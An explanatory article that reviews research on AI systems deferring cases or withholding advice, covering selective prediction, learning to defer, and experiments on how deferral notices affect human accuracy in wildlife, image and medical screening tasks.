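# Telling decision-makers that an AI deferred a case or withheld its advice

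## What does it mean for an AI to defer a case, and what can the person be told?

Some AI systems are designed to answer only the cases they are likely to get right and defer the rest to a person. A program that sorts medical scans, loan applications or wildlife photographs, for example, may be reliable on most of them but close to guessing on the rest. Computer scientists have worked extensively on how to choose which cases to defer. Far fewer have studied what to tell the person who receives them: that the AI deferred the case, why it did, what it would have predicted, or nothing.

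In German breast screening, for example, two radiologists read every woman's mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to call her back. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites where radiologists could choose to read with an AI-supported viewer. The AI model scores each examination from 0 (maximally unsuspicious) to 1 (maximally suspicious), with two cut-offs on the scale. Examinations below the lower cut-off, about 60% by design, are tagged "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If the radiologist judges an examination above the upper cut-off (about 1.5% of examinations) unsuspicious, an alert appears, marks the suspicious region and prompts a second look. Examinations between the cut-offs get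 neither a tag nor an alert.

Suppose the model gives an examination a middling score. The radiologist opens it and sees no tag. She reads the images, judges them unsuspicious, and gets no alert. The software never shows her the score or a message that the model was unsure. She can partly infer the model's uncertainty, because the radiologists who used the viewer had training on the tags and alerts. But when she first opens the examination, a missing tag could mean either that the model has no confident prediction or that it scored the examination as one of the most suspicious and the alert has yet to appear.

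### Who decides, and by what rule

An AI *defers* a case when it leaves the decision to a person, under a rule that applies when the AI's prediction is too unreliable or the person is better placed to decide. It *withholds* its advice when a person decides the case anyway and the AI hides its advice on it. The German radiologists read every examination, so the software was withholding its advice on those with middling scores. It would have been deferring if the clinics had let it clear the low-scoring examinations on its own and sent radiologists only the rest. Authors often use the two words interchangeably. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) treats "selective prediction" and "AI deferral" as synonyms, though the AI it describes hides predictions from clinicians who are treating the patient anyway.

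An AI can also withhold only part of its advice on a case. The model in that work rates three possible causes of a patient's respiratory failure separately, so it can show two ratings and hide the third. In image segmentation, where a model outlines a structure pixel by pixel, the model can withhold its output for a single pixel, although *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) warns that the resulting maps may be too fragmented for a person to review.

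*Selective prediction* usually means that a model predicts only on cases that pass a reliability rule. The share of cases it predicts is its *coverage*, and the cases it passes to people are the *deferred set*. At a target coverage of 90%, about a tenth of the cases go to people (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, *Too Much of the Same*, 2026). A stricter rule lowers coverage and, if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy at all well, also lowers the error rate on the cases it keeps. The idea goes back to Chow's 1970 theoretical work on classifiers that may refuse to answer. *READY or Not* (2026) applies the same trade-off to AI agents in companies, where the system either accepts an agent's work or escalates it.

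A rule of this kind looks only at the model. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that the person matters too, and proposed *learning to defer*: training a model to decide, case by case, whether it or a person should decide. Their example is a melanoma detector that performs badly on non-pigmented tumours. Judged by its own confidence, it should pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting non-pigmented melanoma, the patient is better off with the model's shaky prediction. The training objective makes the difference exact. Let $s_i$ equal 1 when the model passes on case $i$ and 0 when it predicts, and let $\ell$ stand for the cost of an error. Learning to defer minimises

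$$\sum_i \left[(1-s_i)\,\ell_{\text{model},i} + s_i\,\ell_{\text{person},i}\right].$$

The older approach, rejection learning, puts a constant penalty where this expression has the person's loss. Madras et al. prove that the two objectives can be made equivalent if the person's expected loss is the same on every case, which is rarely true. Google DeepMind (2023) described a similar medical system, CoDoC, which estimates when the AI is more accurate than a clinician and when it should leave the case to the clinician.

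The simplest workable rule is the one in the German software: defer when the score lies between two thresholds. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, write it out for a yes-or-no question. If $m(x)$ is the model's score for case $x$, then

$$\text{defer}(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \theta_1 \le m(x) \le \theta_2, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

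Scores near 0 or 1 count as confident answers, and cases with scores in between go to people. One can find the two thresholds by trying every pair on a grid and keeping the one that gives the highest combined accuracy without sending people more than a set share of cases. Bondi's team did this for photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, where the AI had to tell whether an animal was in the picture. The rule deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test images, or about 1%. The AI was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and on 57.7% of those it deferred, which is only slightly better than chance.

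### The human term in team accuracy

How well does such a pair of decision-makers do? Write $c$ for coverage, $a_{\text{kept}}$ for the AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps, and $h_{\text{deferred}}$ for the person's accuracy on the deferred set. Then

$$\text{team accuracy} = c \cdot a_{\text{kept}} + (1-c)\cdot h_{\text{deferred}}.$$

Splitting cases between an AI and a person can produce more correct decisions than either would make alone. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 scans. The AI classifies the 800 easy ones and gets 95% right, or 760. It defers the 200 hard ones to a radiologist, who gets 75% right, or 150, for a total of 910. If the AI had classified every scan and got 60% of the hard ones right, the total would be 880. If the radiologist had classified every scan and got 92% of the easy ones right, it would be 886.

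The last term in the formula is the radiologist's accuracy on the deferred scans, which is 75%. Using her accuracy on all scans, 88.6%, would overstate the result by almost three points. The 75% also has to be measured as she works in the clinic, alongside the AI and with whatever message it attaches. If a notice makes her look harder and she gets 80% of the deferred scans right, the team's accuracy rises to 92%. If the notice makes her less accurate and she gets only 60% right, the team's accuracy is 88%, the same as the AI's alone. Below 63%, the team is less accurate than she would be reading every scan without AI.

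(Under withholding the first term changes as well. A person decides the kept cases too, so $a_{\text{kept}}$ gives way to the person's accuracy with the advice in view.)

Most evaluations never measure the last term under these conditions. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested an approach like the German one on stored mammograms. On examinations from two sites not used to develop the model, a single radiologist caught 87.2% of the cancers that screening had found and correctly cleared 93.4% of the healthy women. The radiologist and AI together reached 89.8% and 94.3%, while the AI alone did worse than the radiologist on both measures. Nobody in this study read a scan that an AI had deferred. For the uncertain cases, the researchers used decisions that radiologists had already made in ordinary screening,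 without AI support. This design required no hypothesis about how people and AI interact, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

Theoretical work takes the same shortcut. *Predict Responsibly* models the human decision-maker as a fixed, unknown function and uses simulated decision-makers in its experiments. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let the system choose both who decides and what extra information that expert receives, because a source that corrects one expert's mistakes may add little for another. Each expert's answer is still a fixed function of the case and the information supplied. The model does not separately represent how an expert's effort or suspicion might change on learning that the AI deferred.

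Jabbour and colleagues state the assumption behind the simulations, which is that when an AI abstains and tells the user so, the person decides as if no AI were involved. This may be true, but it is an empirical claim about people, and stored data from people who worked alone can't test it. The central question about deferral notices is whether the message changes $h_{\text{deferred}}$, and in which direction.

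### What the person can be told

Go back to the radiologist with the middling mammogram. A designer has roughly these options:

- Nothing. The examination arrives with no AI output and no statement of why there is none. This is *unexplained silence*, and the radiologist is free to read it as doubt, as reassurance or as a software fault.
- A *deferral notice*, a message that the AI deferred or withheld its advice on this case. In the clinician experiment by Jabbour's group the wording was "the model defers to you".
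- A notice with a reason. "The image is blurred", "this scan is unlike those the model learned from" and "radiologists do better than the model on this kind of scan" are all possible reasons, and they should not lead to the same conclusion. A blurred image may call for a new one. The last reason, which only makes sense under learning to defer, can hold even when the model is fairly confident.
- A notice with the prediction: the AI has left this case to you, but leans towards "normal". The radiologist gets more information, of a quality that the deferral rule has already judged poor. On the deferred Serengeti images such a prediction would have been right 57.7% of the time.
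- A general explanation given in advance, before any case comes up, of when the system speaks up and when it does not. The German training on tags and alerts belongs here. An explanation of this kind can accompany any of the other options, including silence, but the radiologist has to remember it and apply it to the scan in front of her.

One more combination, showing the AI's prediction without the deferral notice, exists mainly in experiments. Bondi and colleagues tested it alongside three other versions: notice only, both, and neither. People who see only the prediction have no hint that it is doubtful, so it looks to them like ordinary advice.

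### Compared with what?

A claim that a notice "helps" or "hurts" is empty until one knows the comparison group, and three candidates are easy to confuse.

In the *no-AI baseline*, people do the task without any AI. They have not been told about one, do not expect one, and have not seen one succeed or fail on earlier cases. A comparison with this group tests the simulators' assumption.

In a concealed deferral, people know that an AI is involved, but nothing on the screen tells them that it has deferred the case. They may appear to be working alone, but they have been introduced to the AI and may wonder why it has given no advice. Comparing them with people who see a deferral notice isolates the effect of being told.

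When a deferral notice is compared with showing the AI's advice on every case, including those where the advice is unreliable, the notice can lead to better results simply because it replaces bad advice.

The measured effect of a deferral notice depends on what it is compared with. Suppose people get 75% of a set of hard cases right with no AI, 60% when they see the AI's unreliable predictions, and 70% when they get a notice instead. The notice raises accuracy by ten points compared with showing the predictions, but lowers it by five compared with using no AI. The two most direct experiments also use different comparisons. The camera-trap study by Bondi's group compares notices with concealed deferral, although it describes the concealed-deferral condition as people classifying images by themselves. The clinician study by Jabbour's group has a no-AI baseline and a group that saw all the advice,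 but no concealed deferral. Their results therefore can't be compared directly as measures of the same effect.

The cases being compared also have to be similar in difficulty. Deferred cases are harder than average, so comparing them with cases the AI kept mixes the effect of the message with the effect of difficulty.

### When silence is evidence

It is tempting to think that a person who reads something into an AI's silence is making a mistake. Sometimes she is. But a deferral can carry real information about the answer, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the amount:

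$$P(\text{sick}\mid \text{deferred}) = \frac{P(\text{deferred}\mid \text{sick})\,P(\text{sick})}{P(\text{deferred}\mid \text{sick})\,P(\text{sick}) + P(\text{deferred}\mid \text{healthy})\,P(\text{healthy})}.$$

If 100 of 1,000 patients are sick and the AI defers equally often on sick and healthy patients, a deferred patient still has a 10% probability of being sick. A technical fault can have the same effect. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that a coding error in a Scottish screening service kept the images of 29.1% of the women from reaching the AI. Radiologists found cancer at nearly the same rate in the affected and unaffected women, 10.2 and 10.3 per 1,000. An AI result missing because of this error was therefore no evidence about cancer, and neither reassurance nor a warning.

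If the AI instead defers on 30% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, the deferred set contains 30 sick and 90 healthy people, and the probability that a deferred person is sick rises to 30 in 120, or 25%. Such uneven deferral does occur. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays in which the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images. At 90% coverage, the methods deferred between 38.1% and 48.3% of the rarer class. If the test images had about the same mix, a deferred X-ray had a roughly 12% to 16% probability of belonging to the rarer class, about four or five times the starting rate.

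Silence can also lower the probability of disease. Suppose software gives an alert only when it detects signs of disease, and gives none for 20% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. Among the 1,000 patients, 20 of the 100 sick and 810 of the 900 healthy get no alert, so the probability of disease given silence is 20 in 830, or about 2.4%. People used to such a system have good reason to worry less when it gives no alert, but they may react the same way to a system that is silent because it is uncertain.

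The same calculation can be done with real numbers from German screening. Eisemann and colleagues count 2,881 detected cancers among 461,818 women, or 6.2 per 1,000. Only 45 of these were among the 262,055 examinations that the model classed as normal. The other 199,763 examinations included 2,836 cancers, or 14.2 per 1,000. A detected cancer was therefore more than twice as likely in an examination without a "normal" tag as among all the women screened. The direction of this difference is hardly in doubt, but its size may be somewhat overstated, since the count includes only cancers that screening found, and radiologists who saw a "normal" tag may have searched those images less closely.

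The radiologist should be careful about how much she infers from a deferral, for two reasons. First, she needs the deferral rates for sick and healthy patients, and a notice that only reports the deferral doesn't include them. Second, she has seen the mammogram herself. If the model defers because the breast tissue is dense, and she has already taken the density into account, then treating the deferral as further evidence counts the same fact twice. She needs the rates among patients whose images look to her like this one, and the rates for sick and healthy patients may be much closer together in that group than in the whole clinic.

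## Do people decide better when they are told that the AI deferred?

Two experiments have tested this directly. A deferral notice raised people's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points in one and made no detectable difference in the other. Both recruited ordinary people online and used pictures that anyone can judge. The experiments differed in what people saw when there was no notice, how the AI picked the cases to defer, and how hard those cases were for a person.

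### Four messages on the same kind of image

Bondi and colleagues recruited 198 adults for their camera-trap experiment and paid each a flat £7 for 20 to 30 minutes of work. The participants learned what camera-trap images look like and read that an AI would help sort them and sometimes defer. They practised on ten images with help from the AI, which was right on nine. Each participant then judged 80 more images on a scale from "definitely no animal present" to "definitely animal present".

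All 80 came from the 1,297 images that the two-threshold rule had deferred. Each participant saw 20 images with each of four messages:

- nothing about the AI
- the deferral notice alone ("AI model deferred")
- the AI's prediction alone ("AI model predicts no animal present")
- both ("AI model deferred, but predicts no animal present")

Since every participant saw all four messages, a difference between the messages can't come from one group being better at judging the images than another. The researchers also picked the images so that the AI was right on exactly half. A participant who knew and followed every AI prediction would score 50%, the same as the average score from tossing a coin.

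Of the four messages, the notice without the prediction led to the highest accuracy. Participants who saw it got 61.9% of the images right, against 58.4% with neither the notice nor the prediction. Averaged over images with and without a prediction, the notice raised accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%. Averaged over images with and without a notice, the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. All three differences were statistically significant.

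The averages combine quite different results, so the table below splits them by whether the AI's own classification was right. The exact figures come from Bondi and colleagues. The figures marked "about" are calculated from theirs, assuming that each message came with equal numbers of images that the AI had classified correctly and incorrectly, and that participants did equally well on the incorrectly classified images whether they saw the notice alone or both messages.

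| What the participant saw | All images | Images the AI had right | Images the AI had wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.4% | about 66% | about 51% |
| Notice only | 61.9% | about 73% | about 51% |
| Prediction only | about 56.5% | about 71% | 41.9% |
| Notice and prediction | about 59% | about 67% | about 51% |

These splits are rough. For the "nothing" and "notice only" messages combined, accuracy on images the AI got right was 66.3% in a separate image-by-image analysis, while the table implies about 70%. But two patterns are large enough to take seriously.

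Participants who saw both the deferral notice and the AI's prediction did about as well as participants who saw neither, on both kinds of image. They apparently took "deferred" as a reason to ignore the "no animal" prediction that followed. That was sensible, but it meant that the combined message barely helped them.

The gain from the notice alone seems to come almost entirely from images that the AI had classified correctly. On images that the AI had misclassified, participants' accuracy was close to chance with or without a notice. Perhaps a harder look doesn't help there because the images hold too little information for anyone, as when a brown shape at the edge of the frame could be an antelope or a bush. When the AI defers on an image that it would have got right, the team can only lose accuracy, and the notice made that loss smaller.

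### Why the predictions made people worse

The AI was right on half of these images, so one might expect its good and bad advice to cancel out rather than make people's decisions worse.

The gains from correct predictions and the losses from wrong ones didn't cancel out, because participants and the AI tended to make mistakes on the same images. Where the AI was right, most participants who saw no message already agreed with it, so seeing the prediction could correct few answers. Where the AI was wrong, about half the participants had the right answer, and seeing the prediction could lead them to the wrong one. Compared with no message, showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on the images the AI got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. With equal numbers of each, the average loss was 1.8 points.

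The figures suggest that participants followed the AI about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right, although Bondi and colleagues describe the result as people integrating wrong predictions more than right ones. On the images the AI had right, about 34% of participants would have answered wrongly without help, and the prediction corrected a net 15% of them (5.1 out of 34). On the images it had wrong, about 51% would have answered correctly without help, and the prediction misled a net 17% of them (8.7 out of 51). The predictions did more harm than good because there were more correct answers to lose than mistakes to correct. Bondi and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

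Participants also leaned on the AI more when they were unsure. Showing the prediction raised agreement with it by 11.6 points where participants had little confidence in their own judgment and by 4.5 points where they had more. A deferral rule selects images that are hard for the AI, and many of them are hard for people too, so it collects cases in which people are most open to advice that is least worth taking. (The imbalance is not peculiar to wildlife: when people labelled ambiguous product descriptions for Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, wrong suggestions cost them 27 points compared with an abstaining system, while right ones added 7.)

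Two features of the design probably exaggerate the harm. The practice round showed participants an AI that was right nine times out of ten, and then they met predictions that were right five times out of ten. A prediction without a notice gave them no reason to revise their opinion of the AI. And the 50% was the researchers' choice, against 57.7% on the full deferred set. If a right prediction still adds 5.1 points and a wrong one still removes 8.7, the average loss on that natural mix is about 0.7 points rather than 1.8. The break-even point comes when

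$$5.1\,p = 8.7\,(1-p),$$

which gives $p \approx 0.63$. On this reckoning, showing the prediction would start to help once the AI was right on more than about 63% of the cases it defers. A system with a generous deferral rule, which passes on many cases where the AI is only slightly doubtful, might well clear that bar. So the finding that predictions hurt belongs to a set of cases on which the AI was nearly useless, and it shouldn't be stretched into a general rule.

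### How much weight can the 3.5 points bear?

The notice-only result is the best direct evidence that telling people about a deferral helps them, but there are several reasons to be careful with it.

The main uncertainty is how participants interpreted the images without a notice. Bondi and colleagues didn't tell them that the AI had deferred all 80 images. Participants who saw "AI model deferred" on some images and nothing on others could easily have inferred that the unmarked images were ordinary ones. If they took less care with those, their accuracy without a notice would fall below what they would have managed with no AI, and the notice would look helpful by comparison. The 3.5-point difference could come from the notice making people better, its absence making them worse, or some of each. The experiment can't separate these effects because it had no baseline without AI.

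The same mixing makes the notice more informative than it would often be in practice. Suppose a conservation charity installs this system and sends its volunteers only the deferred images. Every image would carry the notice "AI model deferred", so the notice would not help volunteers tell one image from another, and they might stop reading it after the first few. In the experiment, the notice appeared on half of the images, which is closer to a workplace where people review every case and the AI comments on only some of them.

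The difference may also partly reflect which images happened to appear with each message. The researchers made four random assignments of the 80 images to the four messages and gave each participant one of them. The images varied a lot in difficulty, and four random draws don't guarantee that each message was paired with equally difficult images. Suppose accuracy varied from image to image with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points (an assumed figure). If the four draws were independent, chance alone would typically shift the gap between two messages by about four points, which is as large as the effect. The reported significance tests don't account for this, because they treat the participants as a sample but the images as fixed. They are evidence that other participants would probably show the same difference on the same images with the same assignments, but much weaker evidence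 about other images. Pairing every image with each message equally often would have removed the problem.

The participants earned the same £7 however carefully they looked, which left plenty of room for a notice to make them more careful. A professional whose mistakes have consequences may already be more careful and so gain less from a notice. Bondi and colleagues did give the same survey to two experts on the Serengeti images, and both were more accurate with the notice, but two people are too few to settle much. The researchers write that their specific results, with notices helping and predictions hurting, are unlikely to hold across all datasets, uses and levels of expertise.

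The experiment's even split between images with and without animals is less of a concern. Pesenti and colleagues have since found that people classify the majority class less accurately when it heavily outnumbers the other class in a deferred set, but the camera-trap rule deferred 603 images with animals and 694 without, which is close to even.

How much would 3.5 points matter in practice? Applied to all 1,297 deferred images, it would mean about 45 more correct answers. Across the whole test set of about 150,000, the AI makes roughly 3,300 mistakes on the images it keeps. On that scale the notice is a rounding error. (This is only an illustration, since the participants saw a balanced subsample and not the deferred set as it came.)

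Telling people that the AI deferred may improve accuracy on deferred images more than deferring itself does. When participants' accuracy is reweighted to the natural mix of deferred images, it is about 60% without a notice, only two points above the 57.7% the AI would have scored on them. A notice could add another three or four points, and it takes almost no effort to display. If the AI deferred 20% of cases rather than 1%, the same 3.5-point gain on those cases would raise team accuracy by 0.7 points.

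### When the AI hands over the cases that people are good at

The Serengeti rule used only the AI's score. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) tested a system that also considers how likely the person is to be right, a form of learning to defer. The images showed everyday things from 16 categories, such as bears, boats and airplanes, under visual noise that made them difficult for both people and AI. One model learned to classify the images. A second learned from earlier online workers' answers to predict whether a person would classify an image correctly. The system passed an image to a person whenever the second model's confidence was higher than the first's.

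The researchers call this "AI delegation". They paid participants $1.50 for about ten minutes and had them practise on three images without AI. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, each of which labelled 20 images.

- The delegation group read that the AI would decide for each image whether to label it or pass it on. They labelled images that the AI had in fact delegated, and each came with a message that the AI had passed it to them. In between they saw five images that, they read, the AI had already labelled.
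- The hidden-delegation group labelled images from the same delegated pool, but their instructions said only that they would decide on the label for each image, just as before.
- The human-alone group had the same instructions as the hidden-delegation group, but their images came at random from the whole test set.

After excluding people who failed attention checks or misremembered whether an AI had passed them images, the researchers had 196 participants.

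| | Delegation, with notice | Hidden delegation | Human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.51% | 83.73% | 67.13% |
| Task satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Self-efficacy (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

*Self-efficacy* is a person's belief that they can do the task. Both delegation groups scored clearly higher than the people working alone on all three measures, and the researchers could not detect a difference between the two delegation groups on any of them.

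Accuracy rose from 67% to 84% mostly because the AI picked out images that people tend to get right, whereas the human-alone group had different images. The hidden-delegation group gained almost as much without hearing about an AI, so the choice of images accounts for nearly 17 of the 17.4 points. The jump is therefore not evidence that people work better under an AI's direction. Hemmer and colleagues also conclude that the changed mix of images produced the gains.

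The two groups that test the effect of a notice saw images from the same pool, and accuracy was 84.51% with the notice and 83.73% without it. This 0.8-point difference gives no evidence of an effect (p = 0.93), but it doesn't show that there is none. If the three groups were about equal in size, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −3 to +5 points, which includes the 3.5-point gain from the camera-trap experiment. This comparison can rule out a ten-point change in accuracy in either direction, but it was too small to detect a three-point change.

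Hidden delegation, as Hemmer and colleagues call it, also differs from the silence in the camera-trap study. People in the hidden-delegation group had practised without an AI and their instructions didn't mention one, so they had no reason to read anything into the absence of advice. They were in effect a no-AI baseline on the deferred cases. The comparison suggests that people who are told of a deferral perform about as they would have without any AI, at least when the cases suit them.

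#### Does self-efficacy explain the gains?

Hemmer and colleagues propose that delegation makes people more confident in their ability, and that this confidence makes them perform better and enjoy the task more. They tested this with a mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect into the part that runs through an intermediate variable, here confidence, and the part that doesn't.

Self-efficacy accounted for most of the gain in satisfaction but little of the gain in accuracy. Delegation with a notice raised satisfaction by 0.34 points on the five-point scale after adjusting for age, education and similar differences, and 0.29 of that came through self-efficacy. It also raised the number of correct images by 3.44 out of 20, but only 0.47 of that, or about 14%, came through self-efficacy. The likely explanation for the other 86% is that the images were easier for people. The paper's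 summary of self-efficacy as "the underlying mechanism" for the gains in performance is too strong for these numbers.

Even the 14% is doubtful as a causal claim, because the researchers measured self-efficacy after people had finished labelling. Someone who has just recognised 17 of 20 images will probably report more confidence in her skills than someone who struggled and recognised 13. Success may have produced the confidence rather than the reverse, and the researchers can't tell which from this analysis.

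People reported about the same self-efficacy whether or not they were told that the AI had passed an image to them. The group that saw the notice scored 5.29, against 5.37 for the group that didn't. The notice therefore doesn't seem to have made people feel more capable, as it might have if they found being picked by an AI flattering.

The AI and the delegation group together reached 80.01% accuracy, compared with 75.83% for the AI alone on the whole test set and 67.13% for people alone. The AI would have been right on only 60% of the images it delegated. These figures imply that it delegated about 17% of the test set, so a 0.8-point effect of the notice on those images would change team accuracy by about a tenth of a point.

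### Should the person or the AI decide who takes the case?

An AI can defer cases to a person, or the person can look at every case first and pass the ones she finds too hard to the AI. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues compared the two arrangements in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, with 449 online workers who each labelled 100 photographs and earned five cents for every correct answer. The AI alone got 77.0% right and people alone got 71.7%. People who could hand any image to the AI reached 74.0%, which was not significantly better than working alone and was worse than leaving everything to the AI. When the AI handed the images it was uncertain about to people, the combination reached 87.0%.

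The AI passed an image to a person when its confidence in its best answer was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Of the 146 pairings of the AI with a participant, only three did worse than the AI alone. When the researchers made the images blurrier, the AI's accuracy fell to 54%, but handing images to people at the best threshold still beat the AI alone by nine points.

However, nobody in this experiment received an image from an AI. Participants in the "AI delegates" condition labelled all 100 photographs under the same instructions as the people working alone, and the researchers worked out afterwards which of their answers the team would have used. The 87.0% figure therefore depends on the assumption that people would have given the same answers had they known that the AI had passed the images to them. Some error in that assumption would not eliminate the team's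 ten-point advantage over the AI alone. Even if the AI had passed half the images to people, a notice would have had to lower their accuracy on those images by 20 points to do so. Neither of the experiments on notices found a drop close to that size.

Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 453 workers, to find out why people were so bad at handing images over to the AI. They suspected that people might not know a good strategy, or might not want to rely on an AI. So they advised one group to hand over any image they weren't certain about, and for another group they automatically handed over any image for which someone reported less than full certainty. Both groups passed on about a third of their images, compared with 13% for people who chose without advice or a rule, so reluctance wasn't the obstacle. But accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with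 the automatic rule, about what the AI would have scored alone.

The problem was that people misjudged what they knew. Their certainty matched how hard an image was when most people could classify it, but not for the harder images, which fewer than 70% of people working alone had got right. Participants quite consistently handed over the images that felt difficult, but that feeling was a poor guide for the harder ones. In a further experiment, people who saw the correct answer after every image were no more accurate and handed over no more images than people who didn't.

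If people can't tell which of the hard cases are hard for them, a deferral notice from a system that can partly tell may give them information they lack, even though it doesn't hint at the answer. A participant who glances at an empty-looking stretch of savanna and feels sure that nothing is there has no reason to look again until the message "AI model deferred" provides one. This would fit the gain in the camera-trap experiment. Bondi and colleagues suspect that the notice made people concentrate harder, although they didn't record how long anyone looked.

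### Why the two results on notices may differ

Both results may reflect a single true effect of one or two points. The interval around the result from Hemmer and colleagues is wide, and the camera-trap result depends partly on which images happened to be drawn. But if both results are about right, with a gain of several points on the wildlife images and close to nothing on the noisy photographs, there are at least three explanations, and they have different consequences for designing a notice.

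The camera-trap participants without a notice knew about the AI and could take its silence as reassurance, whereas the hidden-delegation participants had no AI whose silence could reassure them. Silence from a known AI may make people careless, while a notice returns them to the way they would work alone. A notice should then lead to better decisions than silence and do about as well as having no AI, which is the pattern in the two experiments. If this is right, a notice is worth having wherever people know that an AI is involved, which is nearly everywhere one would be used. Jabbour and colleagues could test this explanation with clinicians, because their experiment has a no-AI baseline.

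**There was more room to improve on the wildlife images.** Without a notice, people got about 58% of those right, in a task where guessing would get 50%. On the delegated photographs they got 84% right, with 16 categories to choose from. If most of the delegated photographs were easy to recognise at a glance, extra care would add little. But room for improvement isn't enough by itself, because people seem to have gained nothing on the wildlife images that had misled the AI, where they had the most room to improve.

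**People took the notices to mean different things.** The AI in the Serengeti deferred when its own score was middling, while the AI in the other experiment delegated when it expected a person to do better. The Serengeti notice therefore amounts to "this is hard" and the delegation notice to "this suits you". These messages may plausibly have different effects. Someone who believes a case is hard has reason to slow down and doubt her first impression, while someone who believes it suits her has reason to trust that impression, which is dangerous if the AI has misjudged her strengths.

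The evidence for this last explanation is thin. Neither team told participants why the AI had handed over a particular case, so any difference in meaning had to come from the surrounding instructions and the images. A participant in the delegation group who received a noisy photograph from the AI could easily have concluded that the AI couldn't handle it. If participants had understood the message as "this suits you", one would expect their self-efficacy to rise, but Hemmer and colleagues didn't find such a rise.

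We can't tell from the two experiments which explanation is right, because they differ in the images, the rule, the comparison group and the message. A better test would use the same images throughout and vary only what people know. One group would work with no AI. The other four would know about the AI, and on the cases it deferred, each would see one of the following: nothing, a notice with no explanation, "the AI finds this one hard", or "people usually do better than the AI on images like this". If silence makes decisions worse, the group that sees nothing should do worse than every other group, including the one with no AI. If the meaning of the message matters, the two explained notices should lead to different results, and the difference should be largest on images where a person's first impression is wrong.

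## When an AI announces that it is abstaining, do people decide as if it were absent?

If people become careless when an AI they know about gives no advice, and a deferral notice undoes this, then people who get a notice should decide about as well as people who have no AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians judged patients with acute respiratory failure, first without AI and then with a model that either showed all its predictions or replaced the unreliable ones with a deferral notice. With the notice, clinicians made about as many false alarms as without AI but missed more of the conditions that patients had.

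Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, used emergency department records to estimate what would happen if a second model hid an AI's poor predictions. When a prediction is hidden, the simulated clinician makes the decision that the real clinician recorded. When it is visible, she sometimes adopts it, but only if it rates the patient as sicker than she did. She can therefore never miss a patient whom the real clinician caught, so the simulation cannot show whether hiding predictions would cause such misses. Brown and colleagues write that hiding predictions from real clinicians would require more research on how this affects their trust and decisions.

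### Three questions about each patient

In acute respiratory failure, the lungs suddenly can't supply the blood with enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide from it. The experiment covered three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways. A patient can have one, several or none of these.

Each clinician worked through nine written cases based on real patients, each with a medical history, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each case, the clinician rated how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD each were, chose treatments and rated the difficulty from 1 to 4. A likelihood rating of 50 or more out of 100 counted as a diagnosis. A treatment counted as correct if it matched the true diagnosis: antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure, steroids for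 COPD. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's full record to determine the true diagnosis.

Clinicians judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the model's predictions and 134 to see the abstaining version. Three of these six cases had a mix of reliable and unreliable predictions, and the other three had only reliable ones. The main results cover only the conditions for which the model's prediction was unreliable, and compare how clinicians judged them with no AI, with the unreliable prediction shown, and with a notice that the model was abstaining shown instead.

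Clinicians who saw the deferral notice usually still had the model's advice on other diagnoses. For example, the model might score a patient 85 for pneumonia and 20 for COPD, but show "the model defers to you" in place of a heart failure score. The clinician would then have a likely explanation for the patient's breathlessness when deciding about heart failure. In the experiment by Bondi and colleagues, each wildlife image posed a single question, so participants saw no other advice from the AI when it deferred without a prediction.

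Visible answers to neighbouring questions could also affect the clinician's decision. They are evidence, because a patient whose pneumonia explains all her symptoms is less likely to have a second cause. They may also draw attention away from the unanswered question, and the clinician can try to infer why the model answered for pneumonia and COPD but not for heart failure. Comparing this version with no AI measures all of these effects and the effect of the notice together.

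### More misses, but no more false alarms

Jabbour and colleagues first reported the experiment in 2025 and revised their analysis in 2026. The revised figures for the conditions with unreliable predictions are:

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Abstention with notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Rated difficulty (1 to 4) | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

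In 1,000 such decisions, half of them about a condition that the patient has, these error rates mean that clinicians without AI would miss the condition 155 times and raise 200 false alarms. If they saw the unreliable predictions, they would miss it 205 times and raise 275 false alarms. If they saw the notice instead, they would miss it 210 times and raise 205 false alarms.

(These counts imply somewhat higher accuracy than the table does, 58.5% rather than 55% under abstention, for example. In the 2025 analysis the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each outcome, averaging over patients and clinicians, and estimates made in this way need not add up exactly.)

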